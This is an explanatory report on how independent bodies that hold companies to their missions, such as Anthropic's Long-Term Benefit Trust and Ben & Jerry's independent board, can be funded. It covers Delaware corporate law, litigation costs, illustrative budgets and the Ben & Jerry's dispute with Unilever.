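# Funding an Independent Mission Guardian: Company Commitments, Endowments and Their Limits

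## What a mission guardian is and why it needs money

A mission guardian is a body outside ordinary management and investor control whose job is to hold a company to its stated mission. Most companies have no such body. Their stockholders elect the directors, the directors choose the chief executive, and none of them has to answer for any purpose beyond the company's own success. Depending on its design, a guardian may choose some of the directors, withhold its consent from certain decisions, or issue rulings that the company has promised to follow.

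Founders who sell a business may create a guardian so that its values survive the sale, and a company that the public distrusts may create one to take over its most contested decisions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, gave a more theoretical reason when it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how it affects them, but the general public has no contract to bargain over, and Anthropic thought AI might have unusually large effects on the public (economists call such effects externalities). It wanted the Trust to be a check on rare, high-stakes decisions, such as whether the company's leaders examine a future model for catastrophic risks instead of rushing it to market. It did not expect the Trust to intervene in everyday commercial choices.

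A mission guardian has to read, investigate, take advice and sometimes litigate, all of which costs money. The money usually comes from the company the guardian watches.

### What a public benefit corporation leaves open

Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. A company with that legal form may still need a guardian.

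The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter governs both companies. Its section 365 requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit in the certificate of incorporation, the founding document that a company files with the state. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Musk offered far more than the company's advisers thought it was worth. In Gadinis's view, the directors' duties would therefore have obliged them to sell even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that worry against the price.

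They would not have had to give it any particular weight. A PBC director who makes an informed and disinterested decision satisfies the duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it. Dorff and Whitmer (2025) conclude in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* that a PBC's board may lawfully choose profit over purpose. Both had signed an open letter against OpenAI's restructuring plans, so they were not neutral, but the statute's wording supports them.

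Under section 365, a PBC's public purpose creates no duty to the people it is meant to benefit, so outsiders have no claim. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own, singly or together, at least 2 percent of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the plaintiffs need the lesser of 2 percent and shares with a market value of at least $2 million.

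The two tests set widely different thresholds for a very valuable company. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a funding round in May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion. A 2 percent holding would have been worth about $19 billion. The shares began trading on Nasdaq in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the threshold fell to $2 million of stock, which many investment funds and a fair number of individuals can meet.

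Stockholders who meet that requirement can get into court, but perhaps not much further. They must still meet the ordinary rules for suits on a company's behalf, and courts judge directors' decisions by a lenient standard. Damages are also unlikely. Delaware lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for many failings, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, a failure to balance normally counts as neither unless the director had a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise. The only people who can sue also have money in the company, which may weaken their motive to enforce its mission. Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware about OpenAI, states that in the more than ten years the Delaware law had existed, no reported case showed stockholders enforcing a PBC's mission.

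A guardian fills part of this gap. It need not care about the share price, and it may hold powers that no ordinary stockholder has, but it cannot change the directors' duty. The same letter's signatories pointed out that a director elected by a nonprofit has the same obligation to balance as one elected by investors. The nonprofit could fire a director who favored profit, but the replacement would face the same facts under the same duty. To fix this, the signatories proposed a certificate of incorporation that puts the mission first.

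### Trusts, rights and access to court

Anthropic's guardian is a purpose trust, a trust that serves a stated purpose and has no named beneficiaries. In a family trust, the beneficiaries can go to court if the trustee squanders their money. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to do this, so someone else has to hold the trustees to account. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*, in force since August 2025, calls this person an "enforcer". The trust document can name one, and if nobody is available, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, can appoint one. The trustees may use the trust's property only for its intended purpose.

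Information rights are legal or contractual rights to obtain documents, data, briefings or access from the company. Anthropic's Trust, for example, has a right to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. That is more than the public gets, since by default a Delaware PBC must report on its public benefit only to its stockholders, only once every two years, and by standards its own board chooses.

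A remedy is what a guardian can do about a breach, such as removing directors, withholding consent or seeking a court order. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its stock offering, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board.

Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court. A stockholder with $3 million of a listed PBC's shares meets the ownership test to sue over the balancing duty, but a customer of the company does not.

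A guardian can have a great deal of influence over a company and still lack standing to bring a particular claim. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reported shortly before the stock offering that the Trust owned a single share of Class T stock, which carries its voting power but has no economic rights. One such share is far less than 2 percent of the company and seems very unlikely to have a market value of $2 million, so under the wording of section 367 the Trust apparently could not bring a balancing suit by itself. However, others can bring claims to enforce the Trust's own terms. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* includes a passage in which the Trust's lawyers explain that Anthropic may do so, as may groups of stockholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough.

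### Four guardians

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust and gave its trustees the Class T shares. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how these shares let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. The shares bring in no money, so the Trust needs another source of money for its running costs, most obviously Anthropic.

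The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that OpenAI's founders set up in 2015, appoints and can remove the directors of the public benefit corporation that now runs the business. Its wealth is mostly shares in that company, about 26 percent of the equity when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the two sides agreed to an independent board with primary responsibility for the brand's social mission. The business itself has funded both that board and the separate Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which makes grants.

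Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about users' posts. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its advice on general policy does not. Meta pays for the Board through a separate trust. Under the agreement published by the Oversight Board (2023), the trustees must fund the company that runs the Board.

### Why rights cost money

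In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release a powerful new product, and a contract requires it to show its guardian the safety test results first. The guardian receives several hundred pages and has three weeks to respond.

A guardian needs someone to read the material the company gives it, notice which tests were left out, ask for the raw data behind a reassuring summary and perhaps repeat an experiment. Its members seldom have the time to do this and often lack the training. In October 2026, by Kahn's account, the four members of Anthropic's Trust were the chief executives of a global health organization and a national-security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard astrophysicist. Such a group could not spend three weeks on test logs. Nor could its members rely on audited figures, as an investor checking profits can. ABC News noted that a public benefit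 is much harder to measure than profit, and the experts it consulted thought Anthropic had given itself wide leeway in choosing the measure. Without analysts of its own, a guardian would have to rely on the company's explanation of the material.

If the guardian finds that the tests fall short of what the company promised, it needs a lawyer to pursue a remedy. The lawyer has to work out whether the shortfall is a breach, which of the guardian's powers applies, what notice the guardian must give and what happens if the company disputes its reading of the contract. Anthropic's structure shows how specialized this work can be. Besides the Class T stock, it has a Class F share that gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, and Class E stock that gives employees a vote on certain limited questions. A company that resists can pay several law firms out of its treasury.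 Without a lawyer, a guardian with a sound claim may pick the wrong procedure, or may settle because it cannot afford a second year of litigation.

If the guardian has no income, it must ask the company to pay for its analysts and lawyers. Management learns from the request what the guardian is investigating, and can then agree, refuse, offer half, or take six weeks to consider while the release date passes. A finance department that questions every invoice would cause much the same delay without any bad faith. In the Ben & Jerry's case, the company's payments became part of the dispute. The guardian's members may also learn not to start expensive inquiries, and outsiders couldn't tell whether they were holding back or were satisfied with the company's conduct.

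Dorff and Whitmer argued that whoever enforces OpenAI's mission should be "truly independent with the resources and incentives to protect the public interest". They suggested the attorneys general or an independent commission of experts. A state attorney general already has a public budget, but a new commission would need a source of funding.

### Disinterest, power and money

People who call a guardian independent may mean that its members have no financial stake in the company, that it has its own legal powers, or that it has its own money. A guardian can have disinterested members and strong legal powers but no money.

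Anthropic's Trust is a useful example because its design relies heavily on trustees being disinterested. The trustees hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) stated when the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined them. That removes one motive for going easy on the company, but not all of them. A trustee can still move on to a job there, as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, did in August 2026 when he left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

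The Trust also has power, although people disagree about how much. It elects a majority of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported that the founders vote on the remaining directors and on stockholder proposals generally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Anthropic acknowledged something similar in 2023, when it described provisions that let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

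None of this gives the Trust money. Its stock carries no economic rights, which helps to keep the Trust disinterested but also means that the stock provides no income. The trustees cannot count on the new Public Benefit Fund to cover legal fees either. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5 percent of its shares into the fund, a stake worth about $48 billion at the May valuation, but Kahn notes that the fund is separate from the Trust. It will donate to philanthropic organizations and may support people whom AI has harmed, such as workers who have lost their jobs to automation.

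The OpenAI Foundation has the opposite problem. It has power over the board and great wealth, but most of that wealth is OpenAI stock, so the Foundation grows richer as the company's value rises. Meta's Oversight Board has money in a trust. The December 2025 version of the trust agreement, which the Oversight Board (2026) published, gives the trustees powers that include handling legal claims, making contracts and paying the trust's expenses. The Oversight Board has authority over what users may post on Meta's services, but not over the choice of Meta's directors.

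## What the guardian must be able to pay for

A guardian's budget should start from what it would cost to use each of its powers once against a company that opposes their use. A budget copied from a charity of similar size will cover salaries and meetings but may not cover legal fees.

The model guardian is a hypothetical five-member body that oversees a large AI developer incorporated in Delaware. A contract lets it see safety tests before each major release. It elects some of the company's directors and owns one share. Its routine budget is $8 million for a year without a serious dispute with the company. Its contest reserve is $30 million for a serious two-year dispute, mainly to pay for lawyers, experts and investigation. Both totals are illustrative and stay fixed so that readers can compare ways of funding them, but the line items are based on real prices where these exist.

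Lawyers' time in the example costs $700 an hour, about the average rate for the lawyers who challenged Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla. They recorded 19,500 hours worth $13.6 million, according to a 2024 fee opinion of the Delaware Court of Chancery.

### Getting information and reading it

To request information, a guardian has to know roughly what exists. If it asks for "all safety material", it may get a refusal or more pages than it can read. A useful request specifies the model version, the tests and the dates, so an analyst who knows how developers test models should write it with a lawyer who knows the contract.

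The company may then refuse part of the request. Anthropic's agreement with its Trust, for example, lets the company withhold confidential customer information. The guardian's lawyer must work out whether the exception applies and perhaps propose a redacted version. If each contested request takes 40 hours of a lawyer's time, it costs $28,000, and a dozen in a year cost $336,000.

The guardian must also pay for security, because without it the company has a good reason to withhold information. Details of an unreleased model, or of flaws in its safeguards, would be valuable to competitors and attackers, and a company can reasonably refuse to email them to a trustee's personal account. The guardian needs separate computers, records of who opened what, background checks on its staff and someone to manage all this. The model guardian sets aside $500,000 a year for security, which is an assumption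 rather than a market price.

The guardian must also pay people to read the material. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes confirmatory assessments from robustness assessments. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders examine how the developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions follow, sometimes by repeating a test. In a robustness assessment, they examine the same safety claims with different methods. A guardian's permanent staff can do much of the confirmatory work if some of them have run such tests. The model guardian employs ten people at an average cost of $300,000 each, including benefits and taxes, which is probably too little to attract many researchers away from a leading AI company.

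### Testing a model independently

A guardian that reads only published results will mostly see results the company produced itself. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents developers publish about their models, and classes 68 percent of the evaluations as internal.

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives the most useful prices. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests AI agents under standard conditions, spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks, or roughly $4,400 a model. That paid for one attempt at each benchmark, which is weak evidence because an agent's results can vary between runs. On one well-known benchmark, an agent's score could fall from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when the test required consistent success over eight runs. Running everything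 eight times would raise the bill to about $320,000, or $36,000 a model.

Harder tests cost more. In PaperBench, an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. One full run costs about $9,500, so eight runs cost about $76,000. A guardian that put four models a year through both sets of tests, eight times each, would spend about $450,000 a year. The newest models may well cost more to test, because the leaderboard's average includes some cheap ones.

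Public benchmarks may also miss the danger that worries the guardian. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a request to EquiStamp, a testing company, for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments are among the rival bidders. The model guardian's budget includes $375,000 to buy five flaws through a specialist contractor, and another $675,000 for outside researchers to design and run their own tests.

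That brings testing to $1.5 million a year. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, estimated that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. The model guardian's testing budget is at the low end of that range, so the guardian would have to choose which of the company's claims to check.

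The guardian needs enough access to the model as well as money. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks, and researchers often share a single connection with capped use. A guardian with $1.5 million could not spend it well in three days of capped access, so its contract has to specify how long it has access and how heavily it may use the model.

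### Directors and independent advice

The guardian needs money to find directors, although voting its share to elect them costs almost nothing. It wants candidates who understand the technology, have no financial tie to the company and will hold a position when the other directors are impatient. It may need a search firm, and it will need to check references and conflicts of interest. The model guardian budgets $300,000 a year for this, including searches for its own members. Without that money, it would be tempted to pick from a list that management supplied.

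To remove a director, the guardian needs advice from lawyers who don't also work for the company, but the lawyers who know the documents best may be the company's own. The three lawyers who explained Anthropic's Trust on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance had designed and drafted it as Anthropic's outside counsel. That isn't improper, since a company that creates a guardian has to hire someone to write the documents, but the guardian then needs its own lawyers who have studied them before a dispute begins. The model guardian pays an outside firm $1.05 million a year for 1,500 hours of work, which also covers the contested requests.

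### A books-and-records demand

If the company ignores the contract, a guardian with no shares has to sue to enforce it. A guardian that owns stock can also inspect the company's records under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. Section 220 sets no minimum holding, unlike the rule for suits over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty, so one share is enough.

Counsel Stack publishes the current text, which sets out the procedure:

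1. The stockholder sends a written demand under oath to the company's registered office or principal place of business. It must describe the purpose and the records with "reasonable particularity", and the records must relate specifically to that purpose.
2. The company has five business days to reply.
3. If it refuses or stays silent, the stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection.
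4. The company may impose reasonable confidentiality terms and black out unrelated passages. It may also insist that anything in its books and records counts as part of any complaint the stockholder later files on the subject, which makes selective quotation harder.

A stockholder can lose the right to inspect by failing to verify the final version of a demand or by going to court before the five days are up. McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Strict Enforcement of Section 220 Procedural Requirements* describes a case in which stockholders of FloSports, a private company, made several demands and lost on procedure. A guardian should therefore pay for a lawyer from the first demand letter on.

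The purpose of the demand must relate to the stockholder's interest "as a stockholder". Investigating possible mismanagement qualifies if there is a credible basis for suspecting it, which is a low bar. In March 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court held by three votes to two that a judge could consider anonymous sources and evidence that emerged after the demand (Gibson Dunn, *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Rules in Section 220*, 2026). A guardian whose share carries no economic rights should still expect the company to argue that the guardian cares about the mission and has no interest as a stockholder to protect. The guardian could reply that the directors of a public benefit corporation have a duty to weigh the mission, but it would have to pay someone to make that argument.

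Amendments in March 2025 narrowed what a stockholder can get. The law now defines "books and records" as nine kinds of document, including the certificate and bylaws, board minutes, materials given to the board for its decisions, annual financial statements, and questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers. The list does not include emails between managers, and it covers raw safety test results only if they went to the board. If the company has no minutes or financial statements, the court can order a "functional equivalent", but that rule does not cover missing board materials.

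To get anything else, the stockholder must show a "compelling need" and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary and essential. In *Trematerra v. The Affinity Project*, an early decision discussed in Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026), a magistrate compared this test to the rules for obtaining an opposing lawyer's protected working papers, which are notoriously hard to get. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Holmes, Crough and colleagues, 2025) advised companies to hand over formal board papers and resist requests for emails. A guardian could then receive a polished presentation about a safety test but none of the messages in which engineers argued over it.

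A director has a broader right to inspect records, which makes the power to elect directors more valuable. Any director may examine the company's books and "other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably related to the job, and the company has to prove that the purpose is improper. But directors owe duties to the company, so the guardian would need advice on how much information its nominee could share with it.

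Lawyers suing for a company's records often ask for a trial within 60 to 90 days of filing, according to Mondaq's *A Primer on Delaware Books and Records Demands*, but getting the records can take much longer. In *Report Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Default Judgment*, Wright (2025) ruled on a demand by Robert Moran, the former chief executive and largest outside stockholder of Unation, an events company. Moran sent the formal demand on May 2, 2025 and sued on June 24. Unation lost by default because it never appeared through a lawyer, as the court requires of companies. Moran won access to nearly all the records on December 22, almost eight months after the demand. The procedure suits an investigation into something the company has already done, but a guardian with three weeks to respond to a product release cannot rely on it.

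Costs vary widely. A Delaware practitioner writing on Delaware Litigation in 2025 said a section 220 suit costs "substantial 6-figures" in many cases, and recalled that each side spent millions in a dispute with Wal-Mart. In a 2023 case against Blue Foundry Bancorp, the company at first refused to produce any documents and eventually produced 60 pages. The stockholder asked for more than $220,000 in fees for work up to two days before trial. Costs can also continue after a win. In another 2023 case, a manager of a limited liability company who had won at trial incurred about $219,000 in fees and expenses to bring a contempt motion because the company had not complied.

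The court sometimes orders a company to pay the other side's legal fees. Morris Nichols' *Section 220 Fee-Shifting* (2021) reports an award of nearly $1.8 million to stockholders of Gilead Sciences after what the court called "glaringly egregious litigation conduct". The award came eight months after the decision on the records, when the stockholders' lawyers had already done the work. David, a magistrate of the same court, also ordered TAG Fintech to pay fees for needlessly complicating and delaying a records case, but again only after trial. Such awards may discourage some companies from stalling, but they come too late to help a guardian that runs out of money before trial.

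### Injunctions and a full trial

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A guardian might seek one to hold back a release until the company hands over its test results. For a preliminary injunction, it would have to show that it will probably win the case, that waiting would cause irreparable harm, and that this harm outweighs the harm an injunction would do to the company. The Court of Chancery can move fast. According to LexBlog, the judge in *Twitter v. Musk* agreed on July 19, 2022 to expedite the case and set the trial for October. A faster schedule doesn't reduce the lawyers' work, so a guardian needs a large team at once.

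The guardian may also need money to post security for a preliminary injunction. The court's rules require a party that obtains one to give security, in an amount the judge sets, for the other side's losses in case the order proves wrong. For a delayed AI release, the full losses might exceed the model guardian's entire reserve. Its lawyers would have to persuade the judge to accept a small sum, and it is far from certain that they would succeed.

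To take the Tesla case through trial, the stockholder's lawyers used section 220 to investigate, defeated a motion to dismiss, took 17 depositions of fact witnesses and presented three experts. Their expenses came to $1.12 million on top of the $13.6 million of time. The hours were counted only up to the decision after trial, so they exclude the appeal. The work took six years, and doing it in two would take about five lawyers working full time.

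Most disputes would end sooner and cost less. Plaintiffs' lawyers in Delaware merger cases that settled between 2012 and 2024 received a median fee of $4.2 million and an average of $8.3 million, according to JD Supra's *M&A Settlements in the Delaware Court of Chancery Surpass $600 Million*. These fees overstate the value of the work, because the lawyers usually earn nothing when they lose and collect a premium when they win. *Is Delaware Different?*, a study by Choi, Erickson and Pritchard of suits filed from 2017 to 2022, found that the lawyers received $1,692 an hour on average, and that the average award in cases that recovered money was 2.61 times what their time would have cost at normal rates. Dividing the hourly figure by 2.61 gives a normal rate of about $650 an hour, close to the rate in the Tesla case.

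A guardian might find lawyers who charge nothing unless it wins, but it shouldn't budget on that basis. Prestipino and Klausner's *Attorneys' Fee Awards in Delaware* explains that each side normally pays its own lawyers, with exceptions for suits that recover money for a group of stockholders or substantially benefit the corporation. A guardian that forces a company to repeat a safety test recovers no money, and the company will deny that it has benefited. Fees are hard to predict even after a major win. The Court of Chancery awarded the stockholder's lawyers in the Tesla case $345 million, but the law firm Morris James reports that the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the award, allowed only $1 in damages and set the fee at $54.5 million.

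### The two budgets, line by line

| Routine budget, per year | Basis | $ million |
|---|---|---:|
| Members' pay | Five members at $150,000 | 0.75 |
| Staff | Ten people at $300,000 | 3.00 |
| Independent testing | Repeated benchmarks, unpublished flaws, outside researchers | 1.50 |
| Outside lawyers | 1,500 hours at $700 | 1.05 |
| Secure handling | Assumption | 0.50 |
| Liability insurance | Assumption | 0.50 |
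| Finding and vetting directors and members | Assumption | 0.30 |
| Office, accounts and audit | Assumption | 0.40 |
| **Total** | | **8.00** |

The estimates for pay, staffing and insurance are the least certain. The work of a guardian's members is somewhere between that of a charity trustee and a company director, and a fair rate depends on how many days they work. An insurer would price the policy according to the guardian's powers and the company's size.

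Corporate monitors closely resemble guardians. They are outsiders who check a company's compliance after it settles a criminal case, and the company usually pays for them. The US Justice Department revised its policy on monitors in May 2025, and Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025) lists new limits on cost and budget among the main changes. A guardian should expect its company to ask for a spending cap too, and can defend its budget more easily if every line item corresponds to one of the guardian's powers.

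| Contest reserve, two-year dispute | Basis | $ million |
|---|---|---:|
| Contested section 220 suit | About the size of the Gilead award | 1.8 |
| Injunction | 4,000 hours at $700 | 2.8 |
| Full trial | The recorded time in the Tesla case | 13.6 |
| Appeal | 2,000 hours at $700 | 1.4 |
| Experts, investigation and extra testing | The Tesla expenses, plus technical work | 3.0 |
| Separate lawyers for the members | 4,000 hours at $700 | 2.8 |
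| Overruns and higher hourly rates | Remainder | 4.6 |
| **Total** | | **30.0** |

The reserve leaves limited room for higher hourly rates. Its last line would cover an increase to about $855 an hour. At $1,200 an hour, the same plan would cost about $40 million, and the guardian would have to drop a claim, settle earlier or find more money. But a dispute that settled after the section 220 suit and the injunction would use less than a quarter of the reserve.

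### Why the reserve must be separate

The model guardian spends $8 million in a quiet year and about $23 million in each year of the dispute, when it must pay lawyers as well as its staff. If one such dispute happened every ten years, average spending would be $11 million a year. A company could offer that amount each year and accurately describe it as the guardian's average cost, but the guardian would still run out of money in the first year of the dispute unless it had saved the surplus from quiet years.

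Saving within a single budget is hard. Staff can always find a good use for spare money, and a finance department that sees $3 million unspent every year will ask why it keeps paying. A separate reserve that the guardian can spend only on a serious dispute protects the money from both pressures. The guardian also doesn't have to ask for an extra $15 million a year when relations with the company are at their worst.

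The guardian cannot match the company's spending, but it only needs enough money to keep going until a judge decides. The company may contest every step. In the Gilead case, the court thought some companies saw no real downside to fighting records demands too aggressively. If both sides know the guardian can afford to reach a decision, the company gains much less by dragging the case out.

### Protecting the members themselves

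A guardian's members also risk being sued personally. If they remove two directors and the company's shares fall by a tenth, stockholders might sue them for breaching their duties. The company might sue them too, as the terms of Anthropic's Trust allow. Even if the members have done nothing wrong, they need lawyers to defend them. The model guardian's reserve covers 800 hours of separate legal help for each of its five members, at $560,000 a person.

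Three protections work together:

- **Indemnity** is a promise to cover a member's legal costs and, within limits, any damages. It normally excludes bad faith. Its value depends on who gives it. If the company does, a member may have to sue the company to collect during a dispute with it. If the guardian does, it needs money of its own to honor the promise.
- **Insurance** brings in a third party with money. The guardian should have its own policy, because a policy shared with the company's directors may run out on their claims, and many policies exclude claims by one insured party against another. Liability policies also usually cover only claims that someone brings while they are in force. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, so a trustee could be out of office before a lawsuit arrives. Cover has to continue for former members.
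- **Advancement** is payment of legal costs as they arise. Reimbursement pays them afterwards. A member normally promises to repay the money if a court finds that he or she had no right to it.

Advancement is easy to overlook, but it may matter most to someone deciding whether to act. Without it, a retired academic with a sound indemnity could still have to pay a $560,000 bill and wait two years to be reimbursed. Resigning or voting not to act against the directors would cost less.

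### What an underfunded guardian looks like

With $1 million a year and no reserve, the model guardian would have $250,000 left after paying its five members. That would buy either most of one analyst's time or 357 hours of a lawyer's, with nothing left for testing, insurance or an office. The guardian could still hold quarterly meetings, receive briefings and publish an annual letter.

An underfunded guardian would probably have trouble with staffing first. A seat might stay empty for months because nobody had money for a search, or because candidates asked about insurance and withdrew. Vacancies can also have innocent explanations. The 2023 account of Anthropic's Trust provided for five voting trustees, and four people were serving in October 2026, but we can't infer anything about the Trust's funding from that alone. Having no staff at all is a clearer warning sign. The members would come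 to depend on the company's lawyers even to explain what their own powers allowed.

Requests that the guardian never makes are harder to spot, but its accounts would offer some evidence. If a guardian has the right to see safety tests but goes three years without paying for an outside lawyer or an independent test, it is probably not using that right fully.

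## How the company's payments become leverage: the Ben & Jerry's dispute

A company can use money to weaken its guardian without removing any of the guardian's legal powers. Some methods, such as stopping a payment, are obvious, but others look like, and sometimes are, ordinary financial management.

### Five kinds of pressure

The company's simplest method is to pay late or not at all. Suppose the model guardian receives its $8 million a year in quarterly payments of $2 million and has no other cash. Its runway (how long it can keep working if no new money arrives) is three months at most. During a serious dispute, when it spends about $23 million a year, the same $2 million lasts about a month. At 5 percent interest, the company gains $25,000 by holding back one payment for three months, while the guardian has no money for salaries.

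The company can also attach conditions to the money. Many are reasonable, such as keeping proper accounts or protecting trade secrets. As a rough test, conditions on how the guardian spends the money are more acceptable than conditions on who its members are or what they may say. A company that pays only if the members stop criticizing it is using the money to impose a restriction that isn't in the guardian's founding documents.

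Audits are harder to judge. Anyone who gives away millions of dollars may want to know where the money went. But an audit also takes up staff time, and it gives the company documents it can use in a dispute and a reason to withhold payment until the audit ends. The timing, who chose the auditor, who set the questions and who may read the report all help to tell an ordinary audit from a hostile one.

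Disputes over small expenses can do similar damage. Lawyers' invoices usually describe each task, so if the company reimburses the guardian's legal bills, its finance department might read "research on removing directors, 14 hours" before the guardian has decided whether to remove anyone. The company could then refuse to pay for that item, saying it falls outside the guardian's job. At $700 an hour, the guardian would be owed $9,800, far less than a lawsuit would cost.

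The guardian may also restrain itself before the company does anything. Suppose an inquiry would cost $400,000, and the members see a one-in-four chance that the company will respond by withholding next year's $8 million. The expected loss is $2 million, five times the cost of the inquiry. Members who care about the mission might sensibly drop the inquiry so that the guardian survives to deal with something worse. A court would then have no threatening letter or unpaid invoice to examine.

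### The merger agreement of 2000

The Ben & Jerry's dispute may include examples of most of these methods, but the most detailed accounts are letters and court filings from one side, the independent directors and the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, who were fighting the brand's owner. No court has yet decided whether their factual allegations are true.

Unilever paid $326 million for Ben & Jerry's, according to Legal Newsline's *Parent company of Ben & Jerry's defeats class action over Israel boycott* (2025). As part of the deal, it accepted a board with a majority of independent directors, who chose their own successors. *Memorandum of Law in Support* (2026) and *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), two briefs that the Ben & Jerry's Foundation filed jointly with the directors, quote or describe the clauses that later mattered. In the table, "the owner" means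 Unilever's US subsidiary Conopco and its successors.

| Clause | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 6.14(a) | Independent directors serve one-year terms and nominate their successors. The owner may remove one only if a majority of them ask for it in writing. Nobody may elect an "Ineligible Director". |
| 6.14(c) | The owner appoints and removes the chief executive after consulting a committee of the board in good faith. |
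| 6.14(e) and (f) | The board has primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It can block some of the chief executive's decisions, including those on new products and marketing. |
| 6.14(h) | The company "shall continue" yearly contributions to the Foundation unless its activities and performance cease to be "reasonably acceptable" to the owner, or it fails certain other standards. |
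| 6.14(i) | The owner may not prevent the company from meeting these obligations. |
| 9.07 | The agreement disclaims any rights for third-party beneficiaries, meaning outsiders who stand to gain from it. |

A funding commitment is a binding promise by the company to pay, with an amount or formula, a duration and a means of enforcement. The merger agreement included a formula for funding the Foundation. The two sides later disagreed about whether the duty to pay lasted more than ten years, and clause 9.07 made it doubtful that the Foundation could enforce it.

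Neither weakness caused trouble for more than two decades. According to the plaintiffs, Unilever paid the Foundation over $68 million in 24 years, an average of about $2.8 million a year, and never asked for an audit. The Foundation had no other regular source of money.

The independent board is the guardian, while the Foundation makes grants to other nonprofits. Stopping the Foundation's money would therefore not directly take lawyers or analysts away from the board. But pressure on one body could reach the other, because the board decided each year how much the Foundation should receive, and the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, was also a trustee of the Foundation.

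### The West Bank and the first settlement

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The two sides disagree on whether Unilever opposed the decision. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Ben & Jerry's independent board acted over Unilever's objections. In a December 2025 letter to the owner, the board pointed out that a senior Unilever executive had voted for the resolution (Ben & Jerry's Independent Board, 2025).

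The brand's Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, sued. Unilever settled with him in 2022 by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the West Bank. Fortune (2022) reported that the board then voted 5–2 to sue Unilever, with the two Unilever appointees voting against. Unilever replied that it had the right to make the deal and that the deal had already closed. That August, according to Just Food, a judge rejected as "too speculative" the board's argument that customers might be confused.

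The directors say that after the sale Unilever froze their pay and left them to arrange their own security. If this is true, it is the most direct use of money against the guardian in the dispute, because it affected the directors personally. They do not say in their letter how much pay they lost or for how long.

The parties settled in December 2022. Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million, in two equal installments, for donations to organizations that Mittal would choose. Unilever could not unreasonably refuse her choices. An amendment added payments of $2 million a year for at least ten years to Canaan Fair Trade, which supports Palestinian farmers. The settlement thus created new payments that Unilever could withhold in a later dispute.

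The directors describe an early test of this in 2023, when they proposed a donation to Medical Aid for Palestinians, a British charity. By their account, Unilever threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members, then released the money once it learned they were prepared to go to court. That is only their version, but it fits the argument for a contest reserve.

### The second lawsuit and the audit

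The directors sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking statements on Gaza and breaking the settlement. Fortune (2025) quoted their complaint of "inappropriate muzzling". Unilever rejected the claim and promised to defend itself strongly. Earlier that year, its chief executive had said that Unilever took no position on the war in Gaza but that Ben & Jerry's had an independent board that sometimes gave its views (Fortune, 2024).

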